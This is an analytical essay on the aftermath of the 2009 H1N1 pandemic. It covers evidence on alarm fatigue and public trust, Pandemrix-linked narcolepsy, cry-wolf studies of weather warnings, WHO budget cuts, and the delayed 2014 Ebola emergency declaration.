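| Purchases | Vaccine ordered for everyone; antivirals for 80% | No pandemic vaccine | Large vaccine order, delivered late; 85 million stockpiled N95s sent out |
| Official verdict | "Proportionate and effective" (Hine) | Government defended the refusal; ombudsman objected | Planning paid off, but late vaccine hurt credibility |
| What was kept | Antiviral stockpile; the pre-2009 worst case | Money that a vaccine order would have cost | Anthrax and smallpox supplies |
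| What was lost | Years in which to update the 2011 plan | Vaccine for people at high risk in 2009 | Most of the N95 stock |
| Best-supported cause | Planning for influenza, and for treating the sick instead of stopping the spread | Dispute over contract terms; no later decline clearly due to a backlash | No regular budget for renewal; priority for drugs with no other buyer |

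## Whether the public stopped believing health warnings

Fewer than one in ten French people took the H1N1 vaccine. The rest refused it while the pandemic was still going on, before the inquiries of 2010, so their refusal doesn't show that the pandemic left a lasting disbelief in health warnings. To show that the mild pandemic caused alarm fatigue, researchers would need evidence that people trusted health warnings less afterwards, that the mild outcome was the reason, and that people acted differently when the next warning came. Nobody has shown all of this for H1N1, but several studies cover parts of it.

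### Who was asked, and when

The most useful study for measuring change is the Swiss *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012). The researchers posted a questionnaire to 2,400 people in spring 2009, received 950 replies, and wrote to the same people again a year later. 602 people answered both times, so the researchers could see how each person's trust had changed.

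The British and Dutch governments paid for repeated telephone surveys during much of the pandemic. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* (Rubin, Finn and colleagues, 2015) analyses the British surveys, and *Monitoring the level of government trust, risk perception and intention* (van der Weerd, Timmermans and colleagues, 2011) analyses the Dutch ones. Because each survey questioned new people, the results can show that opinion in a country shifted, but not which people changed their minds.

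Two other studies recorded opinion only once. For *Public views of the uk media and government reaction*, Hilton and Smith (2010) held group discussions in Scotland. For *Analysis of public responses to preparedness policies*, Velan, Boyko and colleagues (2013) surveyed Israelis a year after the pandemic had faded.

| Study | Place and dates | People | Method | Can it show change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
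| Bangerter and colleagues | French-speaking Switzerland, spring 2009 and spring 2010 | 602 | Same people, two postal surveys | Yes, in individuals |
| Rubin and colleagues | United Kingdom, May 2009 to February 2010 | 42,420 | 39 telephone surveys | Yes, in the population |
| van der Weerd and colleagues | Netherlands, April to November 2009 | 8,060 | 16 telephone surveys | Yes, in the population, but only up to the vaccination campaign |
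| Hilton and Smith | Scotland, October 2009 to January 2010 | 73 | 14 focus groups | No, except as people remembered it |
| Velan and colleagues | Israel, March 2011 | 2,018 | One telephone survey | No |

### Sceptical from the start

Across a series of British surveys, 55.1% of respondents agreed that "too much fuss" was being made about the risk of swine flu. The share ranged from 47.4% to 70.9%, with dips around the summer and winter peaks of infection, but Rubin and colleagues were struck by how stable it was overall. The belief was already common in the first survey, which began on 1 May 2009, days after the first British cases, so the pandemic's mild outcome cannot have created it. Only about one in ten of the people interviewers reached took part, so the exact percentages may be off, but the same problem affected every survey and is unlikely to have hidden a large rise.

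Some of this early doubt may have come from previous warnings. People in the Scottish groups remembered thinking, before the virus reached Britain, that it would be like SARS, "not coming to much". They became frightened when officials failed to contain it, and relaxed over the summer as friends caught it and recovered. If SARS and bird flu had made people sceptical, that would be alarm fatigue, but it would be a cause of the response in 2009 rather than a result of it. The British surveys cannot test this because they started with swine flu.

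Men, people over 65 and people in professional households were more likely to think there was too much fuss. The sceptics also tended to say that they knew a lot about swine flu, yet they did worse on six true-or-false questions. One of the answers the researchers marked as wrong was that some people would have natural immunity, and many people over 60 turned out to have some. This weakens the case that the sceptics were ill-informed, and it makes older people's scepticism, which surprised Rubin and colleagues, look fairly reasonable.

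The Scottish participants mostly criticised journalists, whom they accused of scaremongering. They thought the government had handled things fairly well, and they were reassured that it had ordered enough vaccine for everyone. A similar order in France soon became a scandal. Hilton and Smith held most of their discussions before the British press began to criticise the surplus, so they could not have picked up a backlash. Their participants were also not typical of the country, since 61 of the 73 were women and the researchers had deliberately recruited pregnant women, parents and people with health problems.

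About half of the participants said they would accept the vaccine. The others worried mainly that manufacturers had developed it too quickly, and some pregnant women mentioned thalidomide, the drug that caused birth defects around 1960. They doubted the vaccine more than the warning, but it is easy to confuse the two kinds of doubt when looking at vaccine uptake figures.

### How far trust fell

In Switzerland, trust fell between the two surveys for seven of the eight institutions that Bangerter and colleagues asked about, all except the governments of other affected countries. Trust fell most for the WHO, the drug industry and medical organisations, although medical organisations remained the most trusted. People who dropped out after the first survey had been no more or less trusting than those who stayed, so the drop-outs do not explain the decline.

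The Swiss study also contains the best evidence that distrust can spread from one warning to another. The researchers designed it before the pandemic to measure attitudes to bird flu. In 2010 they asked half of the respondents about bird flu and half about swine flu, and the answers hardly differed. People had apparently lost trust in how institutions would handle influenza in general, as alarm fatigue requires.

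It is less clear that the mild outcome caused the loss of trust. The second survey ran from March to June 2010, after newspapers had reported the allegations about drug companies and the WHO. Bangerter and colleagues suspected that these allegations explained why trust in the WHO and the drug industry fell together. Everyone in the sample had lived through the mild pandemic, the vaccination campaign and the accusations, so the researchers had no comparison group to separate their effects. A general loss of trust after the financial crisis would also have produced much the same survey results.

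In 2010, 79% of Swiss respondents asked about swine flu or bird flu thought the media had exaggerated the risk. Among those who answered questions about the government's role, 67% thought it had pressed people too hard to get vaccinated, and 44% believed it had played up the crisis to use up its stock of Tamiflu. The researchers asked these questions only in 2010, so it is unclear whether these suspicions were new.

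Dutch trust in the government started to fall much earlier. On a scale from 0 to 15, it averaged 9.29 in April and May 2009, 8.61 over the summer and 8.52 in the autumn, so almost nine-tenths of the drop had happened by the summer. People who distrusted the government's information mostly complained at first that it was incomplete or secret, and later that it was exaggerated. Van der Weerd and colleagues thought the government had confused people by presenting a worst case and then calling the virus mild, which is close to a cry-wolf effect within a single pandemic.

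Yet the Dutch became more willing to protect themselves over the same months. The share who intended to take precautions rose from 27.6% to 54.2%, and the share willing to be vaccinated rose slightly, from 39.9% in the summer to 43.1% in the autumn. The virus was spreading in the Netherlands by then, and people felt more vulnerable to it. Many people who tell an interviewer that they will have a vaccine never do, but a simple loss of trust would have been expected to lower these intentions.

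### Trusting the authorities and refusing anyway

In the Dutch data, each extra point of trust was associated with about 5% higher odds of wanting the vaccine. Trust fell by 0.77 points, which would lower the odds by about 4%. In a population where 43% want the vaccine, that is a drop of roughly one percentage point. The real effect could well be smaller, because this estimate assumes the whole association is causal.

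The Israeli survey by Velan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Of the 1,555 respondents who had not taken the vaccine, 58.6% thought the authorities had promoted it to protect the public. When asked why they had refused it, 60.9% cited their own view of the risks, such as not feeling in danger, and only 57 people chose distrust of the authorities.

About 28% of the surveyed Israelis who trusted the authorities had taken the vaccine, compared with 12% of those who did not. But distrustful people were a minority. If they had taken the vaccine as often as the others, uptake in the sample would have risen from 22% to about 27%, and most people would still have been unvaccinated. The sample also overstated uptake, since only 13% of the population had been vaccinated.

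Gas masks are a useful comparison because Israelis had twice been warned about chemical attacks that did not come. In 1991 Iraq fired 39 missiles at the country, all with conventional warheads. In 2003 the authorities told people to open their mask boxes and fit the filters, but there was no attack. When the government distributed masks again in 2010, about a third of the population had collected one by March 2011. Three-quarters of survey respondents thought everyone should have one. Half of those without a mask said that getting one just hadn't worked out, while fewer than 5% said they distrusted the authorities.

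Two unfulfilled warnings had not made Israelis hostile to a third. However, the masks were free or nearly free, carried no medical risk, and could be left in a cupboard. The missiles of 1991 were also real, so people may have remembered a narrow escape more than a false alarm. People can therefore go on accepting a warning after earlier ones have failed, at least when following it is cheap, safe and easy.

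### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

The H1N1 vaccine did serious harm to some families. In August 2010, doctors in Finland and Sweden linked Pandemrix, the main pandemic vaccine in Europe, to narcolepsy. People with narcolepsy fall asleep during the day, and some lose control of their muscles when they laugh or get angry. One Finnish doctor had suspected the link as early as December 2009, according to *Narcolepsy and H1N1 influenza immunology a decade later*. More than 30 million people in Europe received Pandemrix, which contained an adjuvant, an additive that strengthens the immune response.

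Finland usually recorded between two and seven cases of narcolepsy a year in children but had 40 by the end of 2010, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2021). Finnish researchers then matched vaccination records with hospital diagnoses for the whole country. In *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase*, they put the risk for vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 at 12.7 times that of the unvaccinated, or about one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated.

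English researchers found a similar increase in narcolepsy, with 14 times the risk for people under 19, but far fewer extra cases per dose. *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* reports that they found 9 times the risk for adults, with 0.6 extra cases per 100,000 doses. A Swedish study of 5.8 million people, described by ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, found no increase in people aged 40 or over.

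Researchers had difficulty deciding when a child's narcolepsy began. Parents who had heard about the suspected link to the vaccine might remember the first symptoms as coming after the injection, and doctors who had heard about it might diagnose vaccinated children sooner. *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines* summarises a pooled analysis in which the risk for children was 14 times higher when counted from the first symptoms, but 5 times higher when counted from the diagnosis. Even the lower figure is a large increase. It came to about one extra case per 18,400 doses in the first year.

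The link was weaker elsewhere. In Quebec, which used a similar vaccine, researchers found only 24 cases of narcolepsy in all and estimated the risk after vaccination at 1.5 to 4.3 times normal, depending on the method (*Risk of Narcolepsy Associated with Inactivated Adjuvanted (AS03) A/H1N1 (2009) Pandemic Influenza*). The genes that make people susceptible are less common in some countries, according to the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Narcolepsy?*. Infection may also have contributed, since narcolepsy increased in China and Denmark, where few people had the vaccine, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. But infection alone cannot easily explain why vaccinated children in Finland developed narcolepsy so much more often than unvaccinated ones.

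Sweden vaccinated about 60% of its population and had one of the largest groups of narcolepsy victims. The state has accepted that the vaccine caused about 440 of 740 reported cases, according to *A Dialogue about Vaccine Side Effects*. Its medical products agency estimates that only 150 to 200 people fell ill who would otherwise have stayed well at the time. Nobody can determine the cause in an individual patient, so claims assessors may give patients the benefit of the doubt. The authorities also estimate that the campaign saved about 60 lives. Many people who followed official advice in 2009 therefore had a much stronger reason for regret than learning that the virus was mild.

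### Vaccination after Pandemrix

Distrust after a false alarm and distrust after harm affect different parts of the cost-loss rule. Someone who feels misled about the danger assigns a lower probability to the next threat. Someone whose child was injured by a vaccine may still take the threat seriously but now assigns a higher cost to protection. Both may refuse vaccination, but a government can answer the first person with better evidence about the disease, while the second needs evidence about the vaccine.

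In the working paper *Adverse Health Events and Vaccine Hesitancy*, the economists Miltner and Riberth studied whether Swedes harmed after taking Pandemrix, an H1N1 vaccine, were later vaccinated against COVID-19. They identified 346 people who had reported narcolepsy as a side effect and were diagnosed after the H1N1 campaign began. They compared this group with people who had taken Pandemrix without developing narcolepsy, and with 847 people whose narcolepsy dated from before the campaign. More than ten years later, those who had fallen ill after the vaccine were 40 percentage points less likely to have a COVID-19 vaccination than similar people. Their close relatives were 10 points less likely.

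The effect seems to have come from fear of the vaccine rather than disbelief in the disease. Miltner and Riberth used COVID-19 tests and calls to a medical helpline to gauge how dangerous people thought the virus was, and concluded that changes in this perception did not explain the refusals. They also found that people learned mainly from reactions to vaccines. A serious reaction to another vaccine lowered COVID-19 vaccination by 7.5 points, while a serious reaction to some other drug lowered it by only 0.6. The researchers could not rule out that some doctors had advised narcolepsy patients against the new vaccine, which would explain part of the gap.

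The direct effect was tiny for a country of ten million. A drop of 40 percentage points among 346 people is about 140 missing vaccinations. If each had 20 close relatives, a 10-point drop among them would add about 700 more. The scandal could also have put off many people who only read about it, and Swedish newspapers returned to it when COVID-19 arrived. The study could not detect this wider effect because the people in its comparison groups had read the same newspapers.

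There is little sign that the wider public stopped believing health warnings. For *Intentions to Perform Non-Pharmaceutical Protective Behaviors during Influenza Outbreaks in Sweden*, Timpka, Spreco and colleagues (2014) interviewed 443 Swedes in early 2012, when the narcolepsy cases were still in the news. Half expressed high trust in official information about influenza, though there is no earlier survey to compare this with. Trust was not clearly linked to whether people intended to stay at home in an outbreak, but worry about missing work was strongly linked to it.

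Swedes followed the advice to get vaccinated in 2009, then saw the virus turn out mild and learned that the vaccine, Pandemrix, had injured children. If such an experience usually destroyed public trust, it should have done so in Sweden. Yet *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* reports that vaccination rates there and in neighbouring Nordic countries were still above 97% some years later. Well over 80% of Swedish adults took at least one dose against COVID-19, and uptake was clearly lower in Poland, which had never bought Pandemrix. Countries differ in too many ways for this to prove that the scandal did no damage, and Swedish uptake might have been higher without it.

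### False alarms about ice and tornadoes

Pandemics are too rare for researchers to measure how people's responses change with the number of false alarms. Weather warnings are common enough to study, and psychologists can imitate them in a laboratory. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide, over a series of winter nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but not salting on a freezing night brought a large penalty. Participants saw a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt. The researchers varied the rate of false alarms between groups, counting a false alarm as advice to salt on a night when the temperature stayed above freezing.

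People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. A very low rate also led to worse decisions, which makes sense because an adviser can avoid nearly all false alarms only by giving no warning on many nights when ice is a real possibility.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for the same effect in deaths and injuries. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the rate varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), they compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other influences on casualties. They estimated that where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between places, there would be 12%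 to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is the most worrying result in the field because it is based on actual casualties rather than what people told an interviewer. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways that their data missed.

Surveys of residents about tornado warnings have found mixed results. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported that people were less likely to take protective action in counties with more false alarms, even though their perceptions of the false alarm rate had little relation to the actual rate. In 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto published surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such link. Their respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed there were many false alarms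 were, if anything, more likely to say they took shelter.

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found a similar pattern among residents of the Carolinas who had faced two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they left home for the later storm. How people interpret an escape may matter more than the escape itself. In experiments published in 2012, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became complacent after a near miss that seemed to show they were safe, but more careful when they learned how nearly it had ended in disaster. After 2009, Fineberg's "We were lucky this time" presented the pandemic as a near disaster, while the accusation of a "false pandemic" implied that people had been safe.

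On balance, the cry-wolf effect is real but smaller and less reliable than in the proverb. It also depends on repetition. The laboratory volunteers had many nights to learn that the advice was poor, and people in some American counties hear several tornado warnings a year. One mild pandemic gives people much less to learn from.

### Giving a probability with the warning

LeClerc and Joslyn gave some participants the probability of freezing along with the advice. These participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions than those who got the advice without a probability.

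The cost-loss rule helps explain why. If salting costs one-sixth as much as the penalty, it is worth salting whenever the chance of ice is above about 17%. Salting is therefore the right advice on a night with a 30% chance, even though there will be no ice on seven out of ten such nights. Someone who hears only "salt the roads" will count those seven nights as mistakes, while someone who hears "30%" expects to see dry roads most of the time and has no reason to lose faith. Users who know the probability can also apply their own threshold, so a hospital might salt its entrance at 10% and a warehouse might wait for 40%.

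A probability also makes it possible to check the forecaster fairly. If ice forms on about 30 of every 100 nights with a 30% forecast, the forecasts are good, even though no ice forms on the other 70. In a 2022 review of research on weather forecasts, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that ordinary people can generally use probabilities to make better decisions, although the wording and presentation matter.

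Britain's planning figure of 65,000 deaths came without a probability, and many people took it for a prediction. If officials had put the chance at, say, one in a hundred, the later count of 457 would have been no surprise. But they would have had to defend that probability in July 2009, when they still knew little about how severe the next wave would be, and some people would have taken "one in a hundred" as permission to ignore the virus. Pandemics are also too rare for anyone to have checked the officials' record, as one can with a weather forecaster's. A range of outcomes with rough probabilities would still have been more honest than a worst case alone.

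### Public disbelief as an explanation for 2020

There is fairly good evidence that trust fell in Switzerland and the Netherlands around the 2009 pandemic. The evidence that the pandemic's mild outcome caused the fall is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence that the fall lasted for ten years and changed how people behaved. Questioning the same 602 people from the Swiss panel again in 2020 would have been a good way to find out, but nobody did.

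Many people took COVID-19 seriously without being ordered to. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to compare American businesses on either side of borders between areas with different rules. Customer visits fell by 60% in the spring of 2020, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. But by then people could see the deaths in Italy and New York. Alarm fatigue would have mattered most in January and February, when people had only the warnings to judge by, and behaviour in March cannot show how many had dismissed them.

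Public disbelief is in any case a poor explanation for empty mask warehouses, because governments decide how many masks to store and few voters know the figure. Disbelief could have weakened preparedness indirectly, by making ministers think that spending on pandemics was unpopular, but the direct cause would then have been their fear of a political penalty.

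## The WHO after 2010: budget cuts, Ebola and COVID-19

The WHO was the critics' main target in 2010, and four years later it had to decide whether to raise another international alarm, this time over Ebola. If the backlash did lasting harm anywhere, it should be visible in the WHO's response to that outbreak. Some writers claim that governments cut the money and staff the WHO needed for emergencies because they thought it had overreacted in 2009. Others claim that the WHO's leaders waited too long because they feared being ridiculed again.

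### The budget of 2013

In May 2013 the World Health Assembly approved a WHO budget of $3.98 billion for 2014 and 2015, almost the same as for the previous two years, but it cut funding for "outbreak and crisis response" by 51%, from $469 million to $228 million. Scientific American's *World Health Agency Gets a Grip on Its Budget* reported that the cut worried some public health experts because a new bird flu was infecting people in China and the new coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) was spreading in the Middle East.

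The WHO lost less than the size of this cut suggests, although people often cite it as proof that governments had stripped the organization of its ability to respond just before Ebola. Gaudenz Silberschmidt, an adviser to the Director-General, Margaret Chan, said the cut mainly reflected how hard it was to predict what outbreaks would cost. The WHO would ask governments for more when a crisis came. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts whom Chan appointed to review the WHO's response, confirmed that the WHO had no core funds for outbreak response and relied on donations. The budget line was therefore closer to a forecast of donations than to money the WHO already had. Relying on donations was a weakness because the WHO had to raise money while the virus was already spreading.

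The WHO's separate budget line for preparedness and surveillance rose from $218 million to $287 million (Ravelo, 2013, *WHO proposed budget*). Together, the two lines fell from $687 million to $515 million, or 25%. That is still a serious cut, but the increase for preparedness does not fit the theory that H1N1 was to blame. Governments that thought the WHO had invented a pandemic were unlikely to approve almost a third more to prepare for the next one. According to Silberschmidt, the WHO wanted to help countries deal with outbreaks themselves, as the IHR required, instead of serving as a global fire brigade. This was a reasonable aim, but Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were far from ready to cope alone.

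The staff losses did more obvious damage. The *New York Times* reporter Sheri Fink said in a radio interview, WFSU's *Budget Cuts Hobble The World Health Organization's Ebola Response*, that the WHO had shed about 16% of its staff overall and about 35% in the departments that prepare for and respond to outbreaks. She said that some of the people who left had spent decades fighting epidemics, and that one department central to emergency work shrank from 90 people to 36 in the year before Ebola. This is probably the cut that *Toward a Common Secure Future* (Gostin, Tomori and colleagues, 2016) described as nearly two-thirds of the emergency response unit. The Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported that staff at the WHO's regional office for Africa fell to 10 between 2011 and 2013, which presumably refers to its outbreak team.

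Daniel Bausch, an Ebola specialist, saw the results. He worked for the WHO in Guinea in May 2014 and went to Sierra Leone in July, where he expected to find many more people. The WHO had only one logistician in the whole country, so Bausch travelled alone to Kenema, one of the centres of the epidemic, and organised his own supplies.

### Why the money ran short

The WHO had a deficit of $300 million in 2010, after the financial crisis, and Fink reported that it had to cut about $1 billion from a proposed two-year budget. But its financial problems began before the crisis. Less than a quarter of its budget came from membership dues. Donors supplied the rest and mostly decided how the WHO could spend it. Governments had kept dues at the same nominal level for many years, and according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, the WHO's money had lost a third of its purchasing power since 2000.

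*Global Strategies for the Prevention and Control of Infectious Diseases* attributes the failures over Ebola partly to the WHO's shift from infectious diseases to non-communicable ones, such as cancer and heart disease. But the 2014–15 budget raised funding for non-communicable diseases by only $54 million, which is 22% of what outbreak and crisis response lost. The shift also had a good reason unrelated to H1N1. Non-communicable diseases cause most of the world's deaths, and experts had long complained that the WHO neglected them.

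Neither explanation is complete, because the outbreak departments lost staff at about twice the rate of the organisation as a whole, so someone chose to cut them harder. The backlash may have influenced that choice. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, an article about Ebola in Liberia, argues that the WHO had been retreating from practical disease control since 2006 and that the "overreaction" of 2009 sped up the retreat. That is possible, but H1N1 cannot explain why the retreat began three years earlier, and the article does not show how much faster it went afterwards. Fink mentioned the financial crisis, changing priorities and the donors' "pet projects". She also pointed out that money for emergencies usually dries up once the headlines stop, whether or not anyone thinks the last alarm was false.

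Governments' behaviour after Ebola is the best evidence that they would limit the WHO's funding even without a false alarm. In May 2015, when the epidemic had killed about 11,000 people and the WHO was being widely criticised for doing too little, Chan proposed raising membership dues by 5%, but she had to drop the idea because many governments opposed it. They agreed instead to a $100 million emergency fund, four years after Fineberg's review committee had recommended one. The panel on Ebola thought the world would have been far better placed if governments had carried out the 2011 recommendations.

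The backlash may have made outbreak work an easier target, but the WHO would probably have lost much of this capacity anyway.

### From March to August 2014

In *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, the historian Honigsbaum (2017) reconstructed the WHO's decisions on Ebola from interviews and from internal documents that the Associated Press (AP) had obtained. The AP published its own investigation in March 2015, and Global News ran a version of it as *Emails*. Most of the dates below come from these two accounts.

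| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | A laboratory in Lyon confirms Ebola in blood samples from Guinea |
| 24 March | WHO officials discuss 111 suspected cases and 79 deaths, and recommend an internal "grade 2" emergency |
| Mid-April | A WHO Ebola expert in Africa warns Geneva that the known cases are "the tip of an iceberg" |
| Mid-May | Reported cases fall, and many foreign experts go home |
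| 24 May | A hospital in Sierra Leone admits the first patient there in whom doctors recognise Ebola |
| Early June | WHO staff in Africa suggest declaring a PHEIC, and headquarters discourages them |
| 10 June | Chan receives a memo advising against a declaration |
| 9 July | The American CDC activates its emergency operations centre |
| 20 July | A sick traveller from Liberia collapses at Lagos airport in Nigeria |
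| 30 July | The president of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) urges Chan to declare an emergency |
| 8 August | Chan declares a PHEIC, by which time nearly 1,000 people have died |

The WHO delayed its formal alarm over Ebola for four and a half months, but it was already responding to the outbreak. By early May it had sent more than 100 experts to West Africa, compared with the usual two to five in earlier Ebola outbreaks. According to Medical Xpress (2015), a WHO document described the formal alarm as a way to put pressure on the affected countries and to mobilise "foreign aid and action".

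Nobody can be sure how many lives an earlier alarm would have saved. Bruce Aylward, who led the WHO's Ebola response, told the AP that the overall response had slowed after the declaration on 8 August. But the large foreign deployments, including up to 3,000 American troops, all came after that date. An epidemic that doubles every few weeks is much easier to stop at 500 cases than at 2,000, so the two-month delay probably mattered a great deal.

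### The reasons in the emails

In early June Sylvie Briand, who ran the WHO's department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, told a colleague who had raised the idea of a PHEIC that it was a "last resort". The WHO has to issue recommendations with each declaration, and she thought these might hurt the country without helping to fight the disease. The memo that Chan received on 10 June warned that Ebola might spread to Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, but also that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

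The AP concluded that WHO officials worried about angering the affected governments, harming their mining industries and disrupting the pilgrimage to Mecca that October. According to BuzzFeed News' *WHO*, Guinea's health ministry was allegedly hiding suspected cases to reassure foreign mine workers, and officials feared political trouble if Saudi Arabia restricted travel from Guinea, where most people are Muslim.

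These worries had some basis, because after the declaration more than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what the WHO advised, which made it harder to get health workers and supplies into West Africa. But a government's possible anger is a poor reason to withhold a warning from its neighbours. Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease expert at the University of Minnesota, compared withholding one to not calling the fire department because the trucks might cause a disturbance.

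The WHO denied the charge. Its spokeswoman, Margaret Harris, said that "political considerations did not play a role" and that people had misread the documents, CTV News reported. According to the WHO's internal talking points, people moved so freely between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone that the WHO waited to see whether the virus threatened countries beyond these three. It considered that risk confirmed only in July, when the traveller from Liberia reached Nigeria.

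This defence is weak. Under the IHR a PHEIC requires a risk to other states through international spread, and the virus had already crossed two borders. The memo of 10 June named three more countries at risk, so officials already knew the risk existed. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel also rejected the denial in substance, listing concerns about challenging governments among the reasons for the delay.

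### Whether anyone feared another 2009

The passages that the AP and Honigsbaum quoted from Briand's email and the memo to Chan do not mention the 2009 pandemic. CIDRAP wrote that the AP posted six of the documents online. CIDRAP's summary of the reasons for the delay does not include H1N1 either.

In November 2015, a panel of independent experts set up by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published its report on Ebola. According to the NZ Herald, the panel had seen internal memos showing that the WHO feared criticism if the outbreak turned out to be mild, as H1N1 had. The memos would be direct evidence of institutional caution, but the newspaper did not quote them. It also wrote that the WHO was afraid of upsetting "African dictators", although all three affected countries had elected presidents, so its summary may have been imprecise on other points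 too.

The panel's proposed remedy shows that its members thought political pressure had distorted the WHO's decision. In *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), they recommended that emergencies be declared by a standing committee that was "politically protected" but also transparent, unlike the secret committee of 2009.

The most reliable source on 2009's role in the delay is the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB. The panel met senior WHO staff and visited the three countries. It grouped the causes of the delay under five headings. One of these, the WHO's own political dilemmas, includes the criticism it had received for declaring H1N1 an emergency, along with reluctance to challenge governments, worries about trade, and poor data. The panel did not rank these causes or say who had mentioned H1N1. CMAJ's report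 on the panel gave the H1N1 criticism much more weight, describing the WHO as "smarting from criticism" when it held back.

Adam Kamradt-Scott, a specialist in global health security, found it understandable that WHO officials approached Ebola cautiously. The WHO had faced widespread accusations of crying wolf over H1N1 and several inquiries into its conduct, and its reputation was one of the few tools it had. But he also traced the officials' deference to governments back to 1970, when the WHO's Director-General announced a cholera outbreak in Guinea without its government's consent and member states condemned him for it. Officials who had learned from that episode would have hesitated to offend Guinea in 2014 even if H1N1 had never happened.

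Two of the people involved had particular reason to remember 2009. Keiji Fukuda, who advised Chan in June 2014 to treat Ebola as a regional problem, had faced Wodarg at the Strasbourg hearing. Chan had publicly denied that commercial interests had influenced her H1N1 decision. At least one of them probably thought about how another unfulfilled warning would look.

The WHO was still willing to raise alarms. In May 2014, while Ebola was spreading, Chan declared a PHEIC over polio. She also convened the Emergency Committee on MERS, which mostly affected Saudi Arabia. By the summer of 2015 the committee had met nine times on MERS without recommending a declaration, according to Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015). It did not meet on Ebola until August 2014. A general fear of alarms would not explain why the WHO was so much slower to consider Ebola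 than MERS.

### A disease that experts thought they knew

Honigsbaum explains the difference better. In the 1990s Ebola was famous as a possible biological weapon and the subject of a bestseller, *The Hot Zone*. By 2014 specialists saw it as a neglected tropical disease of remote African forests. About two dozen earlier outbreaks had caused some 2,200 infections and 1,500 deaths in total, and health workers had stopped them with fairly simple measures, such as isolating patients and burying the dead safely. By contrast, the world had spent decades trying to eradicate polio, and new outbreaks put that investment at risk.

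The WHO's procedures reflected this view. Under the IHR, countries must report every case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For Ebola, officials first have to answer a set of questions about how serious and unusual the outbreak is and how likely it is to spread. This makes it easier for a familiar disease to seem unimportant.

People outside the WHO made the same mistake. David Heymann, a veteran of several Ebola outbreaks, told a meeting in London in May 2014 that the virus was too virulent to keep spreading. Pierre Rollin of the CDC came back from Guinea that month thinking the outbreak had peaked. Oliver Johnson, a British doctor in Sierra Leone, recalled that in March both WHO and MSF officials had told him there was no risk of a large urban outbreak. Neither MSF nor the CDC had a reputation for false alarms to repair, so their complacency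 is good evidence that organizations could underestimate the outbreak without fearing a repeat of 2009.

The data were also misleading. Liberia reported no new cases between 9 April and the end of May, and Guinea's weekly count stayed below 50, but many families were hiding their sick because they distrusted the foreign medical teams. Armand Sprecher, an MSF doctor, later explained that the mix of patients should have revealed this. As an outbreak ends, clinics see many people with suspicious symptoms, but few have Ebola. In southern Guinea, MSF saw only a handful of patients, who arrived close to death because they could no longer hide their illness.

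Honigsbaum's explanation best fits the period from March to May. By June the regional office wanted a declaration and cases were rising in two more countries, so it was much harder to defend the belief that Ebola would burn itself out. From then on, the emails point mainly to fear of offending governments.

After H1N1, the WHO introduced a system for grading emergencies, partly to make its decisions more transparent and to avoid new accusations about its advisers. Honigsbaum thinks this system helped lower Ebola's priority. If he is right, the backlash slowed the WHO through the grading system as well as by making its leaders nervous. But he notes that senior officials could have overridden the system, as they did for other diseases.

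The two explanations can also reinforce each other. Under the cost-loss rule, officials are less inclined to declare an emergency if they think Ebola will soon disappear, and less inclined still if they also remember 2010 and expect a failed warning to do a lot of harm. Still, all of Briand's stated reasons would have applied even if nobody had criticised the WHO over H1N1. The backlash probably added to the delay, but the delay would probably have happened without it.

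### New rules for raising the alarm

In June 2013, before the Ebola outbreak, the WHO replaced its six-phase influenza scale with four broader phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. More importantly, it separated the phases from national plans by telling each country to assess its own risk and choose its own measures, so a new phase would no longer trigger the same programme everywhere. This directly addressed the complaint that phase 6 had made governments carry out plans for a lethal virus when they were facing a mild one.

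The WHO also began to assess severity separately from spread, as Fineberg's committee had asked. Its method, published in 2017, has three parts: how easily a virus passes between people, how ill it makes them, and how much strain it puts on health services and society. Countries can practise on ordinary flu seasons, which gives them a baseline for judging whether a new virus is unusual. A virus like the 2009 one could get a high score for spread and a low one for seriousness, so officials would not have to combine the two in a single number.

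These reforms covered only influenza. For any other disease the WHO still had just one formal alarm, the PHEIC, which it could either declare or not. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel recommended an intermediate level so that the WHO could alert the world earlier without declaring a full emergency. The WHO replied that member states could discuss the idea when a committee reviewed the IHR, but they did not adopt it.

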